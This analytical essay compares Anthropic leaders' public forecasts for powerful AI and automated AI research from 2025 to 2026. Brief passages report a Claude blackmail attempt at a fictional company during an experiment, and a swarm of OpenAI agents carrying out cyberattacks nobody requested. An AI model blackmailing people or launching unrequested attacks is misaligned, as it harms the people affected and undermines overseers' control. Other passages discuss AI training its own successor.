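In March 2025, in the passage that Willison quoted, Clark gave Politico a date of late 2026 or early 2027 for powerful AI, the same date Anthropic gave the White House that week. Later that month he recorded an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen. Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* (2025) summarizes his forecast as economic growth of 3–5%, far below the 20–30% that techno-optimists expect, because the physical world resists digital change. When Cowen asked which part of the economy AI would affect last, Clark chose gardening. Like Amodei, he distinguished the arrival of powerful AI from its effects.

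On 25 June, Clark testified to a committee of the House of Representatives about competition with China. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, he wrote that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" (Clark, 2025). "Buildable" is weaker than "built", since a laboratory might be able to build a system before it has done so. He offered the country of geniuses as a useful way to think about powerful AI, but defined it only as "a major advancement beyond today's capabilities". A system well short of Amodei's six properties could meet that definition.

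Clark read that sentence aloud almost unchanged, then gave several other dates when members questioned him. The transcript of the hearing is *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

| Subject | Clark's words | Date, counted from the hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Opening statement | "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027" | Late 2026 to early 2027 |
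| A freeze on state AI laws | "End of 2026 is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive" | December 2026 |
| Keeping the option of state laws | "single-digit years" | Any time up to mid-2034 |
| Who pays for new infrastructure | "3 or 4 years or so" | June 2028 to June 2029 |
| Tests for national security risks | "powerful AI arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027" | Late 2026 to early 2027 |

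Clark's "3 or 4 years" fits the other estimates better than it seems to, because he was giving a date for a conversation about what powerful AI might be doing to society, which could come well after the technology itself. "Single-digit years" is consistent with all the estimates, though it is an odd phrase for stressing how short the time is. The important change is in his wording, which went from "could" to "expect" and then to "arrives". He was arguing that Congress needed to act quickly on a federal framework, and a firm date supports that argument better than a possible one.

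Clark's written wording is close to that of Amodei's April essay. But Clark's spoken "end of 2026" is earlier than any date in the range Amodei gave the Council on Foreign Relations, March 2027 to March 2029. They were describing roughly the same technology, so the two statements conflict. The most likely explanation is that Clark was abbreviating the company's position when he answered questions, since he returned to "end of 2026 or early 2027" before the hearing ended.

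One member also asked how the United States should handle AI that does its own research and development. Clark gave no date for such AI. He said nobody would want a system that "very occasionally tries to blackmail you" to design its successor. He was referring to an experiment in which Claude had attempted blackmail at a fictional company.

In September, *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), his written answers to further questions from the committee, referred to "the 2026-2027 window when we expect very powerful AI systems to emerge". Taken literally, this moved the latest date from about March to December 2027 in eleven weeks. But it also made the earliest date earlier, January 2026, and the sentence comes from an answer about chip exports. Amodei had used the same two years in his January essay on that subject. Clark's sentence looks more like a return to older wording than a new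 forecast.

Two days later, Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025) reported that Anthropic was expanding in Washington to prepare lawmakers for AI "reshaping American industries within the next year". The prediction can't be scored fairly, because the date is in Axios' paraphrase and the article gives no measure of "reshaping".

### Clark's odds on automated AI research

Clark made his most carefully argued forecast in his newsletter on 4 May 2026. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) gave a probability of "60%+" that AI research and development would happen with no human involvement by the end of 2028. Near the end, he wrote "~60%" and defined the threshold as a leading model that can "autonomously train a successor version of itself". He didn't expect this in 2026, and said that if pushed he would give 30% for 2027. He thought a model might train its successor from start to finish within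 a year or two, most likely as a demonstration with a smaller model, because leading models cost much more and need the work of many people.

If Clark's 30% is the chance by the end of 2027, and that chance grows steadily through 2028, it reaches 50% around the end of August 2028.

He based the estimate mainly on public information. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most progress in AI comes from engineering. Researchers enlarge a system that works, see what breaks, fix it and enlarge it again. New ideas that change the whole field are rare.
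2. AI is already good at much of that engineering. The best score on CORE-Bench, which asks models to reproduce the results of published papers from their code, rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025.
3. It was still behind people at some harder parts. PostTrainBench asks models to improve small language models by further training. The top systems scored 25% to 28%, against 51% for versions that human researchers had made.
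4. AI might therefore improve itself without inventing anything radical, only more slowly than it would with original ideas.

The argument is weakest where it moves from results on separate tests to the whole job of research, because a research team has to choose its own goals, while a benchmark supplies a goal and a way to score the result. Clark acknowledged that every benchmark has flaws and relied on the overall trend. He also gave some evidence against his own view. Mathematicians had tried a Google model on about 700 problems associated with Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, only one of which they found interesting. Clark also could not think of a more impressive example of machine insight than Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had surprised experts by playing ten years earlier.

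He gave 2027 only a 30% chance because of this lack of creativity. He also wrote that if nobody had automated AI research by the end of 2028, that would reveal "some fundamental deficiency within the current technological paradigm", and people would have to invent something new. Few of the other forecasts include an explanation of what a miss would mean.

Axios reported the estimate accurately three days later, with the probability and the year intact.

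### Comparing the odds with powerful AI

Automated AI research should be easier to reach than powerful AI, which has to excel in most fields. Powerful AI, described as a "country of geniuses" with Nobel-level skill in programming and mathematics and the ability to work alone for weeks, could almost certainly train its own successor. By any given date, powerful AI should therefore be no more likely to have arrived than automated AI research.

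That makes Clark's two sets of dates hard to reconcile. In June 2025 he told Congress that he expected transformative technology at the end of 2026. Eleven months later he did not expect even automated AI research in 2026, and he gave it even odds of happening by late summer 2028. His expected date for powerful AI had presumably moved by at least 17 months, even if we start from the end of March 2027. That is a slip rate of more than 1.5 months per month. This criticism does not apply to the written testimony, which said only "could".

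The difference from Amodei is smaller. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI might be only one to two years from autonomously building its next generation, which would be between January 2027 and January 2028. "Might be only" is compatible with Clark's 30% for 2027. In June, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws held for another year or two, until between June 2027 and June 2028. Clark's figures imply about 45% for the easier event by June 2028, but Amodei's forecast, unlike Clark's, is conditional on scaling continuing. If scaling has a 75% chance of continuing, and success is 60% likely when it does, the overall chance is also 45%, so the two men could hold the same view.

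### What *When AI builds itself* says about timing

A month after Clark's newsletter, he and Marina Favaro published the company essay on AI that builds AI. It gives no year or probability for full recursive self-improvement. Its timeline labels that stage "20XX?", and the text calls it "not inevitable" but says it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". That last claim depends partly on how quickly institutions prepare, so if they are slow, it would be true at almost any date.

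The essay does date some smaller steps. Many Anthropic employees judged Claude's code to be about as good as human code, and the company expected it to be better "within the year". Claude Opus 3 could complete tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 tasks of 12 hours a year after that. The essay projected that if this trend held, in 2026 AI could complete tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks.

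If the length of tasks that a model completes half the time doubles every four months, it will grow from 12 hours in March 2026 to about 57 hours in December (seven working days) and about 460 hours by December 2027 (eleven working weeks). Anthropic notes that the trend looks the same at an 80% success rate. One requirement for powerful AI is that it can work alone for weeks, and on this projection models could meet that requirement within the years Amodei has named.

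Anthropic thought the larger gap was in judgment, meaning the ability to choose which problems matter and which results to trust. It tested this on 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn. Claude models were given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which was shown how the session ended, then compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 had its proposal judged better 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 64% in April 2026. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' proposals were judged better only about 20% of the time. The improvement is evidence of better judgment, but it doesn't show that Claude could run the research by itself.

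In its essay, Anthropic described three possible futures. It thought the first, a stall in progress, was unlikely. It expected to be heading for the second, in which AI does most of the development while people set the direction and judge the results. It called the third, full recursive self-improvement, "plausible". This is consistent with Clark's 60% estimate, because the second future could lead to the third before the end of 2028. Clark had published his number a month earlier, but the essay left it out. The omission was probably deliberate, because several of the same colleagues had commented on both texts.

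Some journalists made the forecast sound more urgent than the essay did. Nolan's (2026) headline, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, used the word "soon", whereas the essay had compared the date with institutions' readiness. The headline also said Anthropic was urging a global pause, but the essay argued for having the option and said the company expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Clark was vaguer about dates in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), saying that progress would speed up "in coming years".

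### Clark's other dates in 2026

In April 2026, Clark predicted when an existing AI ability would spread to other developers. Anthropic had found that Claude Mythos Preview could detect weaknesses in applications and operating systems, and he told an audience that it was "not a special model". Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026) quotes him as expecting similar systems from other companies in a few months. He expected open-weight models from China, which anyone can download and run, to match it "a year to a year and a half later". That means April to October 2027 if he was counting from April 2026, or as late as early 2028 if he was counting from when the other companies catch up.

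By October there were hints that Clark had moved his date for self-improving AI closer, but not enough evidence to establish that he had. Patrika's *रिकर्सिव सेल्फ-इम्प्रूवमेंट* (2026), a Hindi news report, attributes to him the view that AI could improve itself by 2027. The report paraphrases him without giving a probability, and someone who gives 2027 a 30% chance also thinks it could happen by then.

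There is better evidence that Clark's reason for caution had weakened. On 17 October he gave a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. In his introduction to the text in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) described a trend during the year of AI "beginning to operate at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously". In May he had doubted 2027 because AI had not yet shown much of this kind of originality. In the same issue he also wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", the point at which technology starts to advance too quickly for people to foresee the results. He gave no year for later stages, so this is a judgment about the present and can't replace the May estimate.

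### Kaplan's decision between 2027 and 2030

Kaplan told senators in December 2023 that AI's large impact could begin in the coming decade. Two years later he told The Guardian that by 2030, or as soon as 2027, humanity will have to decide whether to take the "ultimate risk" and let AI systems train themselves, as Landymore reports in *Anthropic’s Chief Scientist Says We’re Rapidly Approaching the Moment*.

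Kaplan's range is for when people will have to decide whether to let AI take over its own training. They have to decide only when the option is real or close, so the range implies that he thinks AI could do this at around that time. But people might refuse. His forecast could then come true without AI ever building a successor, and so could Clark's, which was only about whether a model is able to build one. It's also hard to say when humanity has decided anything, since one company might simply start.

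Kaplan's dates are consistent with those of his colleagues. His earliest, 2027, is the year to which Clark gave a 30% chance, and the range in Amodei's January 2026 essay also begins then. Kaplan also gave a latest date, which Amodei's essay did not. Landymore's headline describes the moment as one "That Could Doom Us All" but omits both years.

### Mann's even odds for 2028

Interviewers introduce Ben Mann as a co-founder, though he is not among the seven named earlier. In June 2025 he was a guest on No Priors' *Will we have Superintelligence by 2028?* (2025). The question in the title is the show's, so citing it as his prediction would be wrong.

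He gave that year himself a month later. In the transcript *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann* (2025), he puts the "50th percentile chance" of reaching "some kind of super intelligence" at "now like 2028". This means he thought it was as likely to arrive after that date as by then. "Some kind of" leaves the threshold open, and "like 2028" could mean any part of the year. "Now" suggests that he had previously given a different date.

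The interview was the Lenny's Podcast episode *Anthropic co-founder on quitting OpenAI, AGI predictions, $100M talent wars, 20% unemployment*. In it, Mann also described a more practical threshold, which he called the economic Turing test. According to the notes in *Benjamin Mann on Anthropic and AGI*, AI passes if it can pass as a human contractor in 50% of jobs, weighted by how much money they involve. He used this test to measure "transformative AI", while his 2028 date was for superintelligence, so 2028 shouldn't be read as his date for passing the test.

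If superintelligence is a stage beyond powerful AI, Mann must have thought powerful AI was more likely than not to arrive by 2028. That fits well with Amodei's estimate of a 70 or 80 percent chance of Nobel-level models by March 2029. It is also compatible with Clark's date of late 2026, if superintelligence follows powerful AI by a year or two.

According to the same notes, Mann's estimate came from *AI 2027*, a scenario that outside forecasters had published that spring. Clark also based his 60% mainly on public data. So two of the co-founders' clearest probabilities depended little on their early access to unreleased models.

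### Whether the company has a common date

For a few months in 2025, Anthropic had something like a common date. Clark gave Politico and Congress the same date as the White House submission, "late 2026 or early 2027", often saying "we". Outside such formal statements, the co-founders seem to share a general expectation of very large changes before about 2030, but no agreed year or probability. Clark wrote his 60% estimate in the first person, and the company essay that followed gave no date.

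Clark's estimate does seem to differ from Anthropic's February 2025 statement that powerful AI would arrive "almost certainly no later than 2030", which implies a chance of about 95%. His estimate leaves a 40% chance that AI still can't build its successor at the end of 2028, and in that case he thinks people will need to invent something new. For both estimates to hold, people would have to invent it and reach powerful AI within two years in nearly nine out of ten such cases.

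## January to June 2026: "1–2 years away", with probabilities attached

Amodei's earliest date for powerful AI was the beginning of 2026. About three weeks into that year, on a Davos panel called "The Day After AGI", the moderator, Economist editor-in-chief Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked whether he still stood by his timeline. She reminded him that he had told her in Paris in 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 there would be a model that could do everything a human could, at the level of a Nobel laureate in many fields.

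According to the World Economic Forum's machine-generated transcript, Amodei replied that it was always hard to know exactly when something would happen. He added, "I don't think that's going to turn out to be that far off."

His answer that the date won't be "that far off" stops short of a yes, because it allows for a miss, though probably a small one. He said he had always imagined that models good at coding and AI research would help produce the next generation of models, and that this loop would speed up development. He gave his forecast about software engineers as a step toward closing the loop. But AI can't speed up every part of it, and he named chips, chip manufacturing and model training time as exceptions. He said it was easy to see how "this could take a few years" and very hard to see how it could take longer.

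If "a few" means three to five, his outer limit was between January 2029 and January 2031. "This" could refer to the loop or to powerful AI itself, though he expects one to lead to the other. He also guessed that progress would go "faster than people imagine", but he didn't say how fast people imagine it will go, so nobody can check the guess.

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said on the same panel that his timeline was about the same as in 2025, when he gave a 50% chance that a system would show all human cognitive capabilities by the end of the decade. He thought coding and mathematics were easier to automate because their output can be verified, while testing a prediction in chemistry or physics may require an experiment. He also thought AI still could not come up with a good question or theory, and that "one or two missing ingredients" might stand in the way.

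### The forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology*

The essay came out the following Monday, 26 January. In it Amodei attributed "1–2 years away" to his 2024 essay, although the range now started a year later. He added that powerful AI could be "considerably further out".

In a note to that sentence, Amodei cited METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete four-hour tasks with 50% reliability. If that task length doubles every four months, it will exceed six working weeks after two years, at the same reliability. His range is therefore reasonable for the part of the definition about working alone. The note gives no evidence about the other parts, such as writing extremely good novels.

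The essay's hedges are hard to reconcile. Near the start, Amodei warned that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", and that AI might not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagined. About a page later he did express a likelihood, when he saw a "strong chance" that powerful AI could come very soon. His clearest forecast is much further down, in a discussion of jobs, where he wrote that he suspected powerful AI would arrive "in much less than 5 years". "I suspect" normally means the speaker thinks something more likely than not, so he apparently expected powerful AI well before January 2031, five years after the essay. Press coverage concentrated on the one-to-two-year timeline, although he had called that only possible.

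He argued for a near date on the grounds that AI's underlying abilities were rising smoothly, even as public opinion swung every few months between thinking AI was hitting a wall and thinking some breakthrough would change everything. Models had begun to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems, and some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing over almost all their coding to AI. If this exponential growth continued, he wrote, it could not "possibly be more than a few years" before AI was better than humans at essentially everything. He thought even this probably understated the pace, because AI was already helping to build its successors.

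"Cannot possibly" is very strong, but it applies only if the growth continues, which he said was not certain. He also exaggerated how far AI had come. He wrote that three years earlier AI was "barely capable of writing a single line of code", but GitHub's Copilot had been completing code for programmers since 2021. Setting the starting point too low makes progress look faster than it was, so extrapolating from it predicts powerful AI too early. In June he put the same starting point four years back, which is still after Copilot's release.

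Amodei also wrote in the essay that China was several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building the country of geniuses was "very likely" to fall within those years. His case for export controls depends on this rough timeline, because if powerful AI took fifteen years to arrive, China would have time to catch up in chips and the controls would matter less.

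### How the press reported the essay

Fortune published two versions of the forecast on 27 January. Its national security story kept the hedge, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reported that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years", and thought this might be Amodei's most explicit prediction yet.

Kahn's version omits the possibility of a much longer wait and treats the end of an "as little as" range as a deadline. The essay's prediction was also not Amodei's most explicit. In March 2025 he had given the Council on Foreign Relations a range of years and a probability, while the essay gives no numerical probability. Semafor, a news site, summarized the prediction accurately, writing that such AI "could be two years away".

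Kahn also called the essay as much a "novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy, since the remedies Amodei proposed suited Anthropic's position in the market. He pointed out that the forecast about code had held at Anthropic but not elsewhere, though he gave its deadline as six to nine months when it had been three to six.

### Amodei's review of his 2023 expectations

In February, Amodei gave the probabilities that the essay had left out, in an interview with Patel titled *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Patel began by asking what had changed most since their conversation in 2023. Amodei said the technology had "gone about as I expected it to go", with "plus or minus a year or two here and there", though he wasn't sure he would have predicted that code would lead the way. He was most surprised by how few people recognized that the "end of the exponential"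 was near. He seems to have meant the point at which AI reaches the level of a country of geniuses, rather than one where progress stalls.

An error of a year or two is small for a forecast about 2050 but large for forecasts this short. In 2023 he estimated two or three years, so being off by two would nearly double the wait or eliminate it. Applied to his February 2026 estimate of "one to two years", the same margin gives a range from immediately to February 2030. He didn't say which of his expectations had come early and which late, so it's unclear whether he tends to predict too early or too late.

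Patel then asked what researchers were now scaling. In 2023 there had been published trends linking computing power to a model's accuracy in predicting text. There was no well-known equivalent for reinforcement learning, which had since become important. Amodei said his view had not changed since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It held that clever new methods matter little, and that progress comes from a short list of ingredients:

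- computing power, and how long training lasts
- the amount of data, and its quality and breadth
- a goal for training that can keep scaling
- techniques that keep the calculations numerically stable.

He said reinforcement learning followed the same pattern as earlier training. On mathematics contests, for example, a model's score is "log-linear" in training time, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. Anthropic saw this on a wide variety of tasks. A log-linear trend is reliable but expensive, because spending must keep multiplying to produce steady gains.

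Patel objected that a system with a truly human ability to learn would not need special training environments for Excel or a web browser. He was loosely paraphrasing the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who doubts that language models are the right approach. Amodei answered that GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, had learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalized poorly. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could continue patterns it had never seen, such as estimating house prices from floor area. He expected reinforcement learning to generalize better too as developers widened the range of tasks. He conceded it was "a genuine puzzle" that models need trillions of words when people need far fewer, but guessed that it didn't matter.

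This is a better argument than the high-school-to-PhD extrapolation of 2024, because it includes a mechanism and a precedent. But it doesn't establish a date. Two people could accept that broader training brings generalization, disagree about how broad it has to be, and arrive at dates ten years apart.

### Ninety percent in ten years, even odds in one to three

Patel said nobody still disputed that AGI would come this century, and asked why Amodei thought it was one year away rather than ten. Amodei's safer claim was that there was a 90% chance of a country of geniuses within ten years. He thought it "crazy" to say it wouldn't happen by 2035.

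Amodei made a bolder claim later, when Patel described the job of his video editors, who learn his tastes and his audience's preferences over several months. Patel asked in what year he would have no preference between an editor who had worked for him for six months and an AI that had done the same. Amodei thought the country of geniuses would be able to do this, and guessed one to two years, "maybe one to three". He called this a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing".

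He returned to the subject several times, and the numbers moved a little each time.

| Amodei's words | Counted from February 2026 | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| "within ten years" | By February 2036 | "90%" |
| "in 10 years" | By February 2036 | "99%, 95%" |
| "within a few years" | By about 2029 to 2031 | "very high conviction" |
| "one to two, maybe more like one to three" | February 2027 to February 2028 or 2029 | "more like a 50/50 thing" |
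| "within a year or two" | By February 2027 or 2028 | "a hunch" |
| "2026, maybe 2027" | January 2026 to December 2027 | "my hunch", perhaps off by a year or two |

It isn't clear whether the even odds apply to two years or three. This affects how the estimate compares with the one from March 2025, when he gave 70 or 80% for a range ending in March 2029. If he meant a 50% chance by February 2028, the two estimates are consistent, because another thirteen months could easily raise 50% to 75%. If he meant February 2029, he had become much less confident about almost the same deadline. I wouldn't read much into that possibility, since he was answering aloud and widened the range mid-sentence.

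In the last row of the table, he restates his prediction from *Machines of Loving Grace*. He told Patel, "I said we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", but he had written only that it could come as early as 2026. In 2024 he had warned Fridman that other people would make his dates sound more certain, and now he was doing it himself. The restatement also fits poorly with his new estimate, because one to two years after February 2026 could still fall in 2027 but not in 2026, the year he named first.

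Amodei's and Hassabis's 50% dates were closer than their exchange at Davos suggested. Hassabis's was the end of the decade and Amodei's was early 2028 or early 2029, so they differed by about two or three years at most. Their thresholds were similar but not identical.

### What the remaining doubt consists of

Amodei split the 10% chance of a miss in half. He assigned about 5% to a ten-year delay caused by outside events, such as turmoil inside several companies at once or an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroy the chip factories. He called this uncertainty irreducible.

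The other 5% reflected his doubt about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR (the gene-editing method) or writing a novel. He had almost no doubt about code, and he was "almost certain" that there was a reliable path to the harder tasks as well.

Patel objected that people improve at tasks whether or not anyone can score them, so if models really generalized, Amodei shouldn't need to treat verifiable tasks separately. Amodei replied that models were already carrying over a good deal of what they learned on verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. In the unlucky case, he said, they would master all the verifiable tasks and many of the others, but not all of them.

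In that case Amodei's forecast would fail on the strict definition of powerful AI, which includes writing and original science, even if AI had transformed software and mathematics. He and Hassabis both regard work that can't be verified as the weak point, but they disagree about how serious it is. Hassabis suspects that it may need an idea nobody has had yet, while Amodei sees a one-in-twenty chance that it will make a ten-year forecast wrong.

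Neither half includes a deliberate slowdown, so Amodei's 90% depends on a political judgment as well as a technical one. In 2023 he had named a slowdown as the main thing that could prove him wrong. By January 2026 he considered it so unlikely that he called stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on. He saw room only for a "slight moderation", in which democracies gave up part of their lead to be more careful, much as he had suggested in April 2025.

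### Learning on the job

Patel's own doubt was about whether models could learn from coaching, which Amodei had not put in either half. For years Patel had tried to give models tasks such as finding the best clips in a transcript. They did "a seven-out-of-ten job", he said, but he could not coach them to get better, as he could an employee. He was skeptical that AI would change the world much without this ability.

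Amodei first named a more ordinary obstacle, that models had to become reliable at using a computer. He recalled scores on OSWorld, a benchmark for that skill, rising from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in 15 months. He also thought models might not need to learn the way people do, because they start with far broader knowledge than any person and can also learn from the material they are given. A model that reads a company's whole codebase learns in one pass what a new engineer picks up over six months. Models could take in about a million tokens (fragments of text, mostly shorter than a word), which he compared to days or weeks of human reading.

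He thought broad knowledge and this short-term learning "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses, though he didn't know for sure. If they weren't enough, he saw a good chance that researchers would solve longer-term learning within a year or two. Patel pointed out that the amount of text a model could handle had not grown much in about two years, and that users reported worse results when they increased it. Amodei called this an engineering problem, not a research one.

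Patel noticed that code is a favorable example for Amodei, because most of what a programmer needs to know is written down in the codebase. A video editor has to know what Patel likes, and most of that isn't written down anywhere. For the country of geniuses to arrive on time, either short-term learning has to be enough for jobs like the editor's, or somebody has to solve longer-term learning in about the same one to two years. Amodei's estimate may already allow for this, but he didn't say how much.

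### How much AI was speeding up AI research

At Davos, Amodei had said his dates depended mainly on the loop of AI building AI. He told Patel he guessed that coding models were making Anthropic's overall progress 15% to 20% faster, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

That is smaller than readers of his January essay might have expected, since he had written there that AI was "already substantially accelerating" the company's work. At a steady 20%, two years of progress would take 20 months, and saving four months would make little difference to whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2030. The near dates depend on the speed-up continuing to grow. He expected it to, and gave 10%, 20%, 25% and 40% as an example of how it might snowball. He had just reported much faster growth than that. If the figure kept tripling every six months, it would pass 100% within a year.

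He also mentioned the main reason it might not. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a process that nobody can speed up limits how much faster the whole process can get. Suppose half the time needed to produce a new model goes to training runs and waiting for chips. Even if AI did all the other work instantly, development would only become twice as fast.

Patel doubted that the gains were real. He cited a study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done, and he asked why the company with the best coding model hadn't pulled ahead of the others. Amodei said the benefit at Anthropic was "really unambiguous", because a company under such commercial pressure had no time to fool itself. He said Anthropic hadn't pulled ahead because the earlier gain of 5% was too small to notice and competitors were using its models too.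 His explanation is plausible, but people under commercial pressure can still misjudge their own output, as the developers in the study did.

### Why Anthropic did not buy more computing power

Patel also argued that if Anthropic expected a country of geniuses so soon, it should want the largest data centers it could get, since such a system would earn trillions of dollars. Yet Amodei had recently emphasized how responsibly his company spent. Patel suggested that this caution would make more sense for someone who expected powerful AI later.

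Amodei answered that he was fairly sure about the technology but much less sure how soon revenue would follow. It might take one year, two, or possibly even five. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, to an annual rate of roughly $10 billion at the start of 2026. If that growth continued, the rate would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. But data centers take a year or two to build, so he had to commit to purchases in advance. If he bought $1 trillion a year of computing power and revenue came to only $800 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

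I think this mostly answers the objection. Someone who sees a 50% chance that powerful AI will arrive in one to three years also sees a 50% chance that it will take longer, and a 50% chance of bankruptcy is too high however large the possible gain. Anthropic's spending is therefore consistent with his hunch, though not with the firmer claim that powerful AI "will" arrive by early 2027 and that revenue will follow promptly.

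In the same conversation he gave an informal test of whether the forecast has come true. "I don't believe we're basically at AGI", he said, and if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in the room and everyone in Washington would know it. This is hard to reconcile with his 2024 comparison to supercomputers, which improved smoothly and never arrived on any particular day. But the test is demanding and useful. By this standard, powerful AI won't exist in 2028 if informed people are still arguing about whether it does.

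### Does 90% fit with "almost certainly no later than 2030"?

A year before the interview, Anthropic's Paris statement had said powerful AI would "almost certainly" arrive no later than 2030. Amodei told Patel there was a 90% chance it would arrive by February 2036. If "almost certainly" means 95%, the two estimates seem to conflict, because the chance of arrival by 2036 can't be lower than the chance of arrival by 2030, but there are several ways to reconcile them.

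"Almost certainly" may have meant 90%, which Amodei called "about as certain as you can be" on a ten-year timeline in the interview. If so, all of his probability for those ten years falls before 2031, leaving none for the next five years. This would be a strange forecast for most technologies, but it matches the failures he described. A war that caused a decade's delay or a method that never quite worked on novels would push the date far beyond 2030.

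His other figures put the chance at 99% within ten years, which is consistent with a 95% chance by the end of 2030. But using them means his estimate of the chance that powerful AI takes longer than ten years fell from 10% to 1% during a single conversation.

Or the thresholds may differ. The Paris statement predicted systems "best thought of" as a country of geniuses, and AI that excelled at everything verifiable might qualify. In that case, the 5% he reserved for unverifiable tasks would no longer apply, leaving 95%, although he would still have to rule out arrival between 2031 and 2036.

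Finally, Amodei may have become less sure. He did not mention 2030 to Patel, though he might have if he were still confident in that limit, since Patel asked him to choose between one year and ten. But Patel had introduced the ten-year period, and Amodei may have just answered in the same terms.

The first reading requires the fewest assumptions, but under it the chance of arrival has to rise from 50% by February 2029 to 90% only 22 months later. More likely, neither he nor the company had worked out a full set of probabilities, and "almost certainly" was a strong phrase in a statement meant to make governments hurry.

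### "Only a year or two longer"

In his June essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if the scaling laws continued for "only a year or two longer". A year or two from the essay's publication is June 2027 to June 2028, but the essay names no calendar year for arrival.

The forecast was still one to two years, so the predicted dates had moved five months later since January. But the claim had become stronger, because in January one to two years was the shortest wait he thought possible, and in June it was the likely wait if scaling held. A reader in January could have inferred that he expected powerful AI in 2029, for example, but by June that date would have required scaling to falter.

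By his account, the evidence had changed in between. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find weaknesses in software, which he said proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become tools of national strategic importance. That shows how capable models already were in one field, but it is weaker evidence about how soon they would match Nobel laureates in most others. He kept some hedges elsewhere in the essay, writing "if my predictions about AI are correct" and allowing for something only "remotely close" to a country of geniuses. He also described a virtual country of 100 million geniuses, twice the population he had imagined in January. Both numbers are illustrations, so the doubling doesn't mean he had raised a forecast.

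The short wait mattered to his argument because institutions are slow. Congress can take several years to pass a law, he wrote, and in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the full country of geniuses. The regulatory process for a new drug typically takes seven or eight years, so a drug that entered it in June 2026 would come out in 2033 or 2034, at least five years after the end of his range.

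He therefore proposed that governments require outside testing of the most powerful models and be able to block the release of dangerous ones. His forecasts give a single date for building powerful AI and releasing it, but under such a law a laboratory might build it in 2027 and have to wait until 2028 or later to release it.

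## July to December 2026: faster progress and the call for a slowdown

In June Amodei wanted governments to test the most powerful models and block the release of dangerous ones. By September he wanted companies to build powerful models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that AI developers should take enough time to make each model safe and let outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. He called this pacing and said it doesn't mean halting training.

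Amodei published the essay on 12 September and gave two reasons for it. The first was that "since roughly this summer" AI had been "advancing drastically faster", mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

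Amodei thought a slowdown could greatly reduce the danger if it gained "even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability" and researchers used the time to make AI act as people intend. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quoted that sentence, including the "if". He didn't say when models would reach those levels without a slowdown.

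### How much faster progress had become

In June Amodei had written that AI was advancing at a "lightning pace", so "drastically faster" is a comparison with a pace he already considered very fast. He gave no figure for the increase.

The nearest earlier figure is Amodei's guess in February that coding models were making Anthropic's progress 15% to 20% faster. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that the company was developing its AI twice as quickly as the year before. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Amodei estimated only the speedup from AI tools, while the year-over-year comparison also includes gains from more staff and chips. Still, if AI tools account for most of the doubling, their contribution grew about fivefold in nine months. Anthropic's ratings of how much of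 its own research Claude leads also rose steeply over the same months.

Amodei had expected something like this in January. At the Davos panel that month, he said that code and research "going faster than we imagine" would be "the key driver", according to a transcript published by the newsletter A Letter a Day. He found the size of the effect very hard to predict, "but something fast is going to happen". In September he named the same cause, and only the size of the effect was new.

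### The September interviews with CBS

Amodei spoke to CBS that weekend. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reported that he called the growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down". In the title of a clip from the interview, CBS said he "didn't appreciate how fast AI would progress".

That seems to contradict what he told Patel in February, when he said the technology had "gone about as I expected it to go", give or take a year or two, but the title may have changed his meaning. A report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızını kavrayamadığı itirafı*, gives a fuller version of his remark in translation. In it, Amodei doubts that he had fully grasped what such fast progress would be like. He is talking about living through fast progress and doesn't say that his forecasts were too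 slow.

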